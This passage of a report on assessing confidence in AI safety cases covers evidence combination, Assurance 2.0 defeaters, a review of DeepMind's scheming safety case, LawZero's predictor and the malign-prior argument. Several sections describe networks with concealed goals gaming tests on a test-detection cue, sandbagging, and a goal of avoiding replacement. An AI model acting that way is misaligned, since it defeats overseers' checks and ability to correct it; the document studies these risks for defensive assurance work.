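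In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then found that the thesis can fail when sources are probably reliable. In one example, a single source has a 75% chance of being reliable and reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but the second lowers it to 67%. Both consequences would hold only about 11% of the time even if the hypothesis were true, so two positive reports suggest that the source always gives positive reports. The probability of this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

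If each consequence had its own independent source, the same figures would give the hypothesis a probability of 93%. Claveau and Grenier prove that two fully independent sources always do better than one shared source in this kind of model. But testing a different consequence does not always do better than retesting the same one, and a small increase in independence can reduce confidence. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

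All of these models assume that an unreliable source provides no information. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) drops this assumption. In its model, reliable instruments make random errors, and biased instruments give reports that their bias does not fully determine. That is probably closer to most tests of neural networks, since even a poor search for goals may find some of them. But a search that cannot detect a certain kind of goal will keep missing it, however many questions researchers run it on. In this way it resembles Claveau's biased source, and repeating it would add much less than using a method with different assumptions.

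### The model applied to a predictor

Littlewood and Wright's model needs only a few changes to fit a predictor. One leg compares the predictor's answers with exact posteriors on small problems, and the other searches its internals for a goal. Both teams need to decide what counts as a goal, so a shared definition takes the place of the specification:

| Software system | Predictor |
|---|---|
| Probability of failure | Whether it has a goal strong enough to matter |
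| Specification | Definition of a goal |
| Test oracle | Detector that decides whether internal activity reflects a goal |
| Verification result | Match with exact posteriors on small problems |
| Test result | Search of the internals |

Suppose the definition covers only preferences about outcomes that the question mentions. The first team writes coin problems in which a high answer would win someone a prize, and checks that the predictor still gives the exact posterior. The second team trains its detector on networks that prefer such prizes. Now suppose the predictor's actual goal is to avoid being replaced by a newer version. That goal gives it no reason to distort its answers to the coin problems, and the detector was never trained on an example of it. Both tests would probably give favourable results.

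The following numbers are only an illustration. The definition has an 80% chance of being adequate, and the detector has an 80% chance of working. When a leg works, it clears 90% of predictors without a goal and 15% of predictors with one. When it doesn't work, it clears 90% of both. Each leg alone then clears 30% of predictors with a goal overall, which gives the same Bayes factor of 3 as the tests at the start of this section. Starting from even odds, the two together give:

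| When the detector works | Combined Bayes factor | Confidence in no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the definition | 9 | 90% |
| 95% of the time if the definition is adequate, 20% if not | 5.1 | 84% |
| Only if the definition is adequate | 4.5 | 82% |

Further legs that rely on the same definition add almost nothing. Five of them would have a combined Bayes factor of just under 5, compared with 243 if they were independent. There is a 20% chance that the definition is inadequate, in which case all five would be as likely to pass a predictor with a goal as one without, so no number of such legs can give a Bayes factor above 1/0.2, or 5, which corresponds to 83% confidence. Improving the definition would help much more. If it had a 95% chance of being adequate, the two legs in the last row of the table would give 93% confidence.

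This version leaves out one connection in the original model, where a wrong specification also makes the system itself worse. The same could happen here if developers used the definition to decide what training should guard against. Goals they overlooked would then be more likely to develop, which would lower confidence further.

A favourable result can also lower confidence. Suppose the comparison with exact posteriors is very strict. If the definition is adequate, the problems are hard enough that only 20% of predictors without a goal pass, along with 2% of those with one. If the definition is inadequate, the problems are too easy and every predictor passes. A pass is therefore evidence that the definition is inadequate, and the detector works only if the definition is adequate, as in the last row of the table.

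A clean search of the internals raises confidence from 50% to 75%, but a pass on the exact comparison then lowers it to 64%. A pass is much more likely when the problems are easy, so it raises the chance that the definition is inadequate from 30% to 71%. Without the search, the same pass would have raised confidence from 50% to 62.5%.

Researchers can prevent this by setting a tolerance loose enough that nearly every predictor without a goal passes, including those with ordinary approximation errors. But a looser tolerance leaves more room for a predictor with a goal to distort its answers. Researchers would have to measure how often each kind of predictor passes, which requires networks known to have goals.

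The training argument could add useful support because LawZero's theorem concerns harm rather than goals, so a mistaken definition of a goal would not undermine it. But both this argument and the exact-inference argument rely on the posterior being the right standard, so a misleading prior or misleading data could defeat both.

Shared assumptions are easy to miss in a large safety case. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, note that engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, which doesn't show when one problem affects several branches. In a railway example with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, they added details such as authors, reviewers and test equipment to the evidence. Their program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report in under three hours, and showed that she had approved almost all of the verification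 reports. Doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top-level claim by about 68%. Developers of a predictor could similarly label each partial argument with the definition of a goal it uses, and check how much of the case would remain if that definition were wrong.

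## The view that confidence comes from removing doubts

The calculations in the previous section only help if someone has noticed that two tests rely on the same definition. Many safety engineers treat noticing such things as the main work. They think an argument deserves trust when people have looked hard for specific reasons it might fail and have answered each one, and they assign probabilities only afterwards, if at all.

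Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases by removing doubts. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) require a justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers have considered objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This falls short of certainty, because a component can always fail and evidence can always be misleading.

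### Claims, side-claims and defeaters

An author breaks the top claim into subclaims, and breaks those down further until each one rests on evidence. Each step should be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true. Any condition the step needs becomes a side-claim. For a predictor, the parent claim might be that the network has no goal, the subclaim that a search of its internals found none, and the side-claim that the search would have found a goal if there were one. The team's records can establish the subclaim, so nearly all the doubt is about the side-claim.

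Bloomfield and Rushby keep long technical justifications outside the argument, in what they call theories. They borrow an example in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case might rest on Tim's licence, his clean record, his reputation and the lack of any recent upset in his life. Whether those four facts are enough depends on research about young drivers, which specialists should write up and defend separately. The case cites that research and shows that it applies to Tim. LawZero's theorem could serve as a theory in the same way. A case that cited it would need side-claims to establish that training started from random weights and that R_shell and C_bad are small.

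Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters, partly because people who write an argument tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. They must either refute each defeater or record it as a residual doubt and explain why they think the risk is small. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Finally, the evaluators write a "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy.

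### Five defeaters to one step

Consider the step from "no search found a goal inside the network" to "the network has no goal". It could fail in at least five ways:

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The search method cannot detect the kind of goal that this network has. | Researchers plant many kinds of goals in similar networks, and a team that does not know which networks have them finds nearly all of them. |
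| The goal is active only in situations that the team never tried. | Logs show that the search covered realistic guardrail questions, and the team also finds planted goals that are active only on rare questions. |
| The team saw signs of a goal but took them for the network's model of someone else's goal. | When researchers alter that internal activity, the only predictions that change are those that depend on what that person will do. |
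| The company deploys a different network from the one that the team searched. | Digital fingerprints of the weights match, and the team repeats the search after any further training or compression. |
| Developers used the same search during training and adjusted the network until nothing showed up. | Training records show that search results never influenced the network or the choice of version, and a second method that the developers had never used also finds nothing. |

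The first two answers depend on measured detection rates. They also face a defeater, because planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Researchers could try to plant goals more naturally, or the reviewers could record this as a residual doubt. The reviewers could accept that doubt only by showing that the risk is small, which would be hard for a guardrail on a capable agent. Unless this defeater is answered or accepted, the step fails even if the team has fully answered the other four.

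### When to stop looking

There could always be a sixth defeater. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries such as cars, defence and aviation. Twelve had used defeaters. One of the twelve said this helped their organisation find about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. But the interviewees had no clear rule for when to stop looking for more defeaters.

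Comparing separate reviews gives a rough idea of how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another, working alone, finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so she probably found about half of all there are. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the two together found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kinds of problem.

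Researchers also disagree about whether answering a defeater should add confidence. Diemert and colleagues explain that some think it should, while others think it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the objection. One proposed score is the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. A score of 24 out of 25 doesn't mean 96% confidence, because the remaining defeater may be enough to defeat the argument. People writing the argument can also raise the score by rewording ordinary claims as defeaters and then answering them.

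It seems that answering a serious objection should make anyone who already had that worry more confident. But discovering 25 problems that nobody had noticed is also evidence that there are more.

### Probabilities for arguments already judged sound

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attach probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. Each probability is an assessor's degree of belief in a claim. They intend the probabilities mainly for finding weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering.

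Their earlier methods multiplied the confidence in each subclaim or added up the doubts. Both make confidence fall at every level of a large argument, even where the subclaims reinforce each other. In the new method, assessors first decide how the subclaims are related, and this choice matters a great deal. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
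|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

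The last row shows how they treat diverse subclaims. They define concerns as all the situations, consistent with what is known, in which the parent claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some of these concerns. In their example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code disabled in normal use. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the analysis also eliminates 90% of the concerns that testing left, so the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

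Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby require reviewers to judge both subclaims true before calculating anything, so reviewers cannot drop one and rely on the other.

The calculated confidence of 99.5% is then multiplied by confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying this way assumes that there is no support at all if the side-claim is false. If the only worry is that the analysis might add nothing to the tests, confidence in that case should still be 95%, and the weighted average of the two cases is about 99%.

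The product of doubts can also count the same starting confidence twice. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that a predictor has no goal because of how developers trained it. Coherence tests alone would raise this to 95%, and a search of the internals alone would leave it at 90%. The search adds no evidence, so Bayes' rule gives 95% for the two together if they are independent. The product of doubts gives 99.5%, because it multiplies a 5% doubt by a 10% doubt. If the assessor had started at even odds and reached the same 95% and 90% from each source alone, Bayes' rule would give 99.4%, which is close to the product of doubts.

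### The criticism of computed confidence

In a 2016 NASA report, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence. They varied the methods' own examples and got implausible results. One example was an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

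Other results depended on how the author had divided the argument. Averaging one subclaim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Graydon and Holloway also showed that one very weak subclaim can be masked by 19 strong ones. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

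Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their reviewers would have rejected the argument with the hopeless hazard list before calculating anything. Even if someone did the calculation, including the side-claim in the multiplication would give 0.009%. They call the splitting example contrived, because each small part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

This deals with hopeless subclaims but not with middling ones. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a search would have found a goal if there were one still has to decide whether to call that side-claim true. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that logical assessment cannot express such differences in certainty, and give this as a reason to supplement it with numbers.

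Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build safety cases. All of them used some form of review, and as a group they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study describes the habits of one experienced group. It did not test whether those habits lead to better decisions, and one interviewee thought that people rely on peer review too much.

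### Probabilities that nobody states

Anyone who approves a system accepts some amount of doubt, even if they refuse to calculate a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people often decide informally how much doubt is acceptable, or never state it. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

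The unstated probability can be worked out from a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby write the overall risk as

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is confidence in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a guardrail carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm over a year if its predictor has no goal, and a 1 in 20 risk if it has one. At 90% confidence, the overall risk is about 1 in 200. Someone who approves the guardrail under a limit of 1 in 1,000 is acting as if P were at least 98.2%. Writing that figure down lets other people ask what evidence supports it.

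### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts. The first was that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. The second, based on test results, was that Gemini lacked the required level of at least one of these abilities.

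*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument with Assurance 2.0. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other, then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They made their own model of the deployed system and list of ways it could cause harm, attached defeaters to individual claims, and wrote three counter-cases against the parts the case relied on most.

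Barrett and colleagues' first defeater concerned the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument and tests covered only harm through scheming, in a loosely described internal deployment. They recommended either narrowing the claim to scheming in that deployment or adding arguments for the other ways a model could do harm. They also could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or whether the system included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

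The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither event involved concealment. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both events were also accidents, so they count against the broad top claim more than against a claim about scheming. But they show that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change.

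The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, and the case could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The evidence therefore supports a much narrower claim than the top claim.

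Barrett and colleagues gave no overall probability because some defeaters, or doubts about the argument, were unresolved. They had tried comparing how likely each result would be if a claim were true or false, but found the likelihoods too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent to report numbers. The two people who did this found that it helped their own understanding, though its outputs were not directly useful.

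The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems in about four person-months. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 in particular, because Bloomfield is one of that method's authors and the reviewers say many of their later concerns had already come up, at least in outline, when they first read the case without a structured method.

### Safety as something built in

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a broader criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases. They argue that the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which researchers often cite to justify it, supports AI safety cases only if researchers also adopt the practices behind that record. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They argue that most AI safety cases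 are instead written after development has finished, to justify deployment.

Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Bird-strike tests are only part of the argument that an engine is safe, and much of the rest concerns design decisions that engineers made to reduce the risk. An AI developer who mainly reports that tests found nothing dangerous leaves out those design decisions. Feakins and colleagues also object to cases that attach evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

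Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative argument for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while holding other aims. They group controls by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards, and put evidence under each group. This shows where evidence belongs, but the cited techniques would still have to work well enough to support the claims that rest on them.

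The criticism applies less to LawZero's argument, which is mostly about how developers train the predictor. But a safety case for a finished predictor would need records from that training, including how the automatic process labelled the data and whether anyone changed the rule for choosing a version. If developers retrained the predictor on new data, they would have to answer the five defeaters again for the new network.

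## The view that no available combination is enough

Sceptics can accept that each kind of evidence has some weight and still refuse to rely on the claim that a predictor has no goals when a mistake could be catastrophic. They worry that a predictor could pass every available check for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A network that passes tests on purpose

The methods for combining evidence come from engineering, where faults are accidental. A smoke alarm and a sprinkler may fail independently in accidental fires, and a good record of past fires would show this. But an arsonist can disable both, so the record is a poor guide to how often they would fail together in an arson.

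A network with a concealed goal could pass several checks for the same reason. Suppose its goal is to be widely used and it can recognise test questions. It might give the exact posterior on coin problems, consistent answers to paraphrased questions and accurate harm estimates in trials, because failing any of these would get it withdrawn. Even if researchers have found that the checks fail independently on ordinary faults, that finding would not apply to this network.

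A network with a well-concealed goal passes behavioural tests about as often as one with no goal, so a pass has a Bayes factor of about 1. If a reviewer starts with a 90% probability of no goal, 9% of a clumsy goal and 1% of a well-concealed one, a network that passes perfect tests for clumsy goals still has about a 1.1% chance of having a goal, and more such tests will not lower it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, which is some evidence that networks can behave this way. However, LawZero's design avoids the training by imitation and reward that they blame for such problems.

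One reply is that this argument assumes that a capable hidden agent exists, which is the question at issue. The argument gives no reason to think such networks are common, but a safety case has to show that they are rare, and behavioural tests can't show this. The reviewer's 1% has to come from other evidence, such as the training argument or an inspection of the network's internals. A hidden agent would find it harder to mislead an inspection, since a network probably has less control over how its weights look to researchers than over its answers.

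Another reply is that a predictor without memory or feedback has few ways to coordinate a deception. A human fraudster remembers what he told the auditors and learns from near misses, but LawZero's predictor would need a strategy that worked the first time, even though training had never rewarded that strategy for working.

That makes deception harder, but a deceptive strategy could be as simple as answering accurately unless a certain cue appears. Many copies of the network could follow this rule without communicating. They would only need a cue that separates tests from real use.

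Researchers can remove many of the cues that distinguish tests from real use by replaying real guardrail questions as tests, without acting on the answers. A network with no memory could not tell the replay from the original. But researchers can only replay situations that have already come up, so they have to simulate the network's first real chance to do serious harm, and the network may be able to tell the simulation from the real situation.

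### When the correct posterior is unsafe

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the exact posterior could itself be dangerous under a well-known prior. This report has so far treated the exact posterior as the standard for honest prediction and considered only the danger from networks that depart from it.

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program of L bits has a weight proportional to 2^−L. To predict what comes next, one discards the programs that conflict with the data so far and averages over the rest, which no computer can do exactly.

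Suppose someone uses this prior to predict the data from a camera. Christiano's argument, which Mark Xu also explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), goes roughly as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. Xu's example of how little this may take is Conway's Game of Life, in which very simple rules for a grid of cells produce rich patterns.
2. Some of these universes probably contain agents with preferences.
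3. These agents could work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and that events in their own universe affect its predictions.
4. They could make some easily described part of their universe reproduce the camera's data, so that their program stays in the running.
5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they could change the output to influence it.

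The ordinary explanation of the data may not easily win, because its program has to describe our physics and then pick out one camera from everything in the universe, which takes many bits. The agents' program only has to specify a simple universe and a simple way to read data from it, because the agents find a camera worth imitating on their own. Even if they chose to do this only one time in 1,000, that would add only about 10 bits.

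Suppose the ordinary program takes 500 bits and the agents' program takes 490. The agents' program then has 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. More data does not change this ratio as long as both programs fit it perfectly, so the posterior would assign about 99.9% probability to whatever the agents chose to show next. If the lengths were swapped, the agents' program would have about 0.1% of the weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, so much of the debate is about which program would be shorter.

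One objection is that the agents can't see which part of their universe the program outputs, or how it encodes it. For every program that writes a 1 in some state, another of the same length writes a 0. The agents would have to guess, and each guess carries a penalty in bits. Defenders reply that the agents can try many channels using few resources, and that the ordinary program also needs many bits to pick out one camera.

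In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the writer nostalgebraist objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A reply argues that the agents only need to understand a predictor well enough to control it. This may take much less computing than running the predictor, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

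Cole Wyeth used to think that this was not really an attack, because if there is good reason for the prior to predict interference from people running a simulation, then we should expect it too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he is now partly persuaded, with many reservations, because the universal prior does not account for being run on a computer. It could therefore be wrong about its situation in a way that its users are not.

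David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the conclusion doesn't depend on the universal prior. If he is right, choosing a different prior may not be enough to avoid it.

LawZero's proposed prior is similar. Bengio and colleagues treat causal models as programs, give each one some prior probability, and suggest a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. Their models differ in having to explain statements with sources and dates rather than an unlabelled stream of bits. This may help, because the ordinary explanation could then need a shorter description to pick out the right data, though Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much shorter.

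### Does LawZero's reply cover this case?

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate the posterior, they expect people could detect it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also expect the guardrail to become more cautious, because a posterior that correctly models a malicious agent will give high probability to the harm that agent causes. They rely on their theorem to address the case of a hidden planner in the network's weights.

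The point about caution holds for an agent in our own world, such as a saboteur waiting for access to a power station. It fails in Christiano's scenario because the agents there control what the posterior predicts. If they wanted the guardrail to approve a program that would wreck a power grid, they would make the data in their universe show the grid running normally afterwards. Their hypothesis would then predict no harm, and the posterior would assign harm a low probability. The guardrail would approve the program, which would wreck the grid in our world, where the hypothesis is false.

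Asking for explanations may not help either. Users could ask how likely it is that outside agents are shaping the data, but the hypothesis may also determine the answer, and the agents could make it "very unlikely". Researchers might do better by examining the leading causal models directly, but only if they could understand a program that simulates a universe.

The theorem does not apply to a network that reproduces this posterior, because the network has no errors to coordinate. The reply therefore covers a network that departs from a good posterior, but not a case where the posterior itself favours such a hypothesis. Comparisons with exact posteriors on small problems would not reveal this case either, because the prior in a coin problem, for example, contains only hypotheses about coins.

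The argument is still speculative, and it may not matter for the predictors people can build. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that any real system can only approximate Solomonoff's method, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. A network with limited computing power can't simulate a universe to answer a question about a database. Developers could also choose a prior that penalises slow programs. One reader of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests this should work because even a program that reasoned abstractly about the agents might have to simulate them.

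Sceptics have a stronger case against LawZero's fallback result, which relies on the predictor approaching the posterior. If the posterior is unsafe, more computing power brings the predictor closer to making unsafe predictions.

### Choosing what to compute

Some critics think that a predictor can't become very capable without also becoming an agent. Good scientists choose which questions to ask and which experiments to run. Suppose cities with more police also have more crime. The figures alone don't show whether crime leads cities to hire police or whether police record crimes that would otherwise go unreported. Changing the number of police in some cities would help settle the question.

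A predictor can learn from experiments people have run. It can also rule out some explanations by assuming that causes come before effects, a restriction Bengio and colleagues place on their causal models. For new questions, they would let software outside the predictor gather information under written rules. This seems workable, but it may be slower than training a system to investigate for itself. If developers compensate by training a larger predictor for longer, the extra training might produce some of the internal planning they wanted to avoid. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

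Even a predictor that never runs an experiment has to choose what to think about. A component that makes this choice has a goal over computation if it picks each step because that step should make the answer more accurate. A goal over the world would lead it to pick steps for their effects outside the system. A component could be very good at choosing useful sub-questions about a bank without having any goal about whether the bank survives.

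In LawZero's design, the Explainer does much of this choosing when it proposes statements for the predictor to assess. If the predictor were perfectly coherent, the Explainer could not bias the result, because for any statement z,

P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm if z) + P(not z) × P(harm if not z).

In theory, the right side has the same value whichever statement the Explainer picks, but with a real network the value can vary. Suppose a predictor, asked directly, gives a script a 2% chance of damaging a database. It also gives a 40% chance that the script deletes live records, a 60% chance of damage if it does, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The weighted average is about 25%. An Explainer that never raised deletion would leave the estimate at 2%.

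An Explainer can therefore bias answers only on questions where the predictor is incoherent, but those are also the questions where explanations can improve the answer. A system that gains a lot from careful reasoning thus also depends heavily on whatever directs that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues count the Explainer's contribution as part of the predictor's output, so their theorem covers a biased combination of the two, subject to the same doubts about R_shell and C_bad.

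Tools make the two kinds of goal harder to keep separate. A component could improve a forecast of a server room's temperature by reading a thermometer or by taking control of the air conditioning. Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool only if it reduces error on the current question and its result enters the predictor purely as information. They also want any learned component that chooses tools to be judged by whether it lowers the loss, not by some effect in the world.

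Limiting success to the current question is a useful safeguard. A component that planned for accuracy over many years would have a reason to acquire more computers, while one working on a single answer would have much less use for them. Read-only tools would also prevent the air-conditioning problem. But these rules govern what training rewards, and researchers would still have to check what the component had learned.

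### Predictions that change what they predict

A capable predictor also has to model its own influence, because some of its answers will affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues want a released probability q to satisfy

q = the predictor's probability of the event if the system releases q.

When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, there may be several accurate forecasts, or none. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Both 5% and 90% would be accurate forecasts, so a predictor with a goal could choose whichever served that goal.

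Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice of forecast to the software around the predictor, which could follow a published rule to prefer the less harmful one. This is a good answer to the worry that modelling influence leads directly to using it, because the predictor only predicts what would follow from each forecast, and people can inspect the rule that chooses one.

The rule can still have bad effects that nobody intends. Suppose police patrol a street only if the forecast chance of a burglary is at least 50%, and a patrol cuts the chance from 70% to 10%. No forecast then matches the chance that results from releasing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software could release the number that comes closest. That number is just under 50%, which is about 20 percentage points too low and leaves the street without a patrol. A forecast of 70% would be 60 points too high, but it would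 prevent most burglaries. The guardrail would not block the lower number if withholding the forecast also meant no patrol, because releasing it would add no risk.

The software also depends on the predictor's estimates of what would happen after forecasts it never releases. In the bank example, suppose the predictor wrongly estimates that the bank would have a 40% chance of failing after any forecast below 30%. The software would find only one consistent forecast, 90%. Unless the designers had included bank failures among the harms the guardrail blocks, the software would release that forecast and depositors would rush to withdraw their money. The bank would probably fail, and the forecast would look accurate. Nobody would learn that the 40% estimate was wrong, because nobody would see what happened after a lower forecast.

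## Must every part hold, or is one enough?

Much of the disagreement between the four views depends on whether all the partial arguments must hold to support the no-goal claim, or just one. Each argument a team adds is one more thing that can be wrong if all must hold, but a backup if one is enough. A safety case can appear to contain several backups when it actually needs every part.

### When every premise has to hold

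An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion follows only when all its premises are true. Suppose there are six premises, each with a 5% chance of being false. Picture 100 equally likely ways the world could be. Each premise is false in 5 of them, so at least one premise is false in at most 30, and in fewer if some of the false cases overlap. All six premises therefore hold in at least 70. In general,

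P(at least one premise is false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ,

where each d is the doubt about one premise. Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the premises are related. If the six premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If they are all false in the same 5 cases, it is 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an argument of this type for the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect any novel cyberattack within a day, the developer has to update the safety case within five days of that, and the system has to go offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The assessors' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the union bound guarantees no confidence in the overall claim, while multiplying the confidences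 gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby think the product is exact here, because each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

### When one leg is enough

An argument is disjunctive if any one of its legs would establish the conclusion alone. Suppose there are three legs, each with a 20% chance of being unsound. The conclusion loses all its support only if all three are unsound. In the picture of 100 cases, that can happen in at most 20, since all of these cases must be among the 20 in which the first leg fails. The general limits are

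max(0, d₁ + … + dₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all legs fail) ≤ the smallest d.

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The lower limit comes from applying the union bound to the chance that at least one leg holds. If each of three legs has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is between 0 and 20%, and is 0.8% if they fail independently (0.2^3).

The same three doubts give very different results in the two structures:

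| | Best case | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 20% | 48.8% | 60% |
| One is enough | 0% | 0.8% | 20% |

Failing together is the best case in the row where all three parts must hold, because the failures then spoil fewer cases overall, and the worst case in the row where one is enough, because when one part fails the others fail too. The range can be wide even with two parts. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 49% confidence in each of two subclaims, where confidence that at least one is true could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Assuming independence gives 74%.

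### Three legs on one premise

Most real cases mix the two structures. Suppose all three legs rely on a single premise that has a 5% chance of being false, and each leg has a further 20% doubt of its own, independent of the others. The total doubt is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^3 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

The shared premise accounts for 87% of the total doubt. A fourth leg of the same quality would lower the total only to about 5.2%, and adding more such legs could never bring it below 5%, which is the doubt about the shared premise. Halving that doubt would lower the total to 3.3%. If the legs also failed together for reasons other than the shared premise, the total would be 24%.

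*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses a similar structure for arguments that depend on their context. It first combines the alternative legs, then combines the result with the contextual premise. But its formula gives each part a weight. If the alternatives together have a weight of 1 and the context has a weight of 0.8, the formula gives 18% confidence in the claim even with no confidence in the context. That may be right for a premise the argument can partly do without, but a premise that every leg needs should have a weight of 1, which reduces the 18% to zero.

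### Bridging premises

Suppose a team reports that its predictor matches the exact posterior on test problems, that no search of its internals found a goal, and that it keeps no memory between questions. These look like three legs for one conclusion. But the reports concern a set of answers, a search and a piece of software, and each needs a further premise to reach the conclusion that the network has no goal:

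| Finding | Bridging premise |
|---|---|
| The predictor matches the exact posterior on test problems. | Any network with a goal strong enough to matter would depart from the posterior on these problems. |
| No search of the internals found a goal. | The search would have found any goal strong enough to matter. |
| The predictor keeps no memory between questions. | No goal strong enough to matter can operate without such memory. |

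Guiochet and colleagues multiply confidence in a finding by confidence in its bridging premise, as Assurance 2.0 does with side-claims. If a team is 99% sure of its test results but only 60% sure of the bridging premise, the leg provides about 59% confidence. Repeating the tests until the results are certain would raise this only to 60%.

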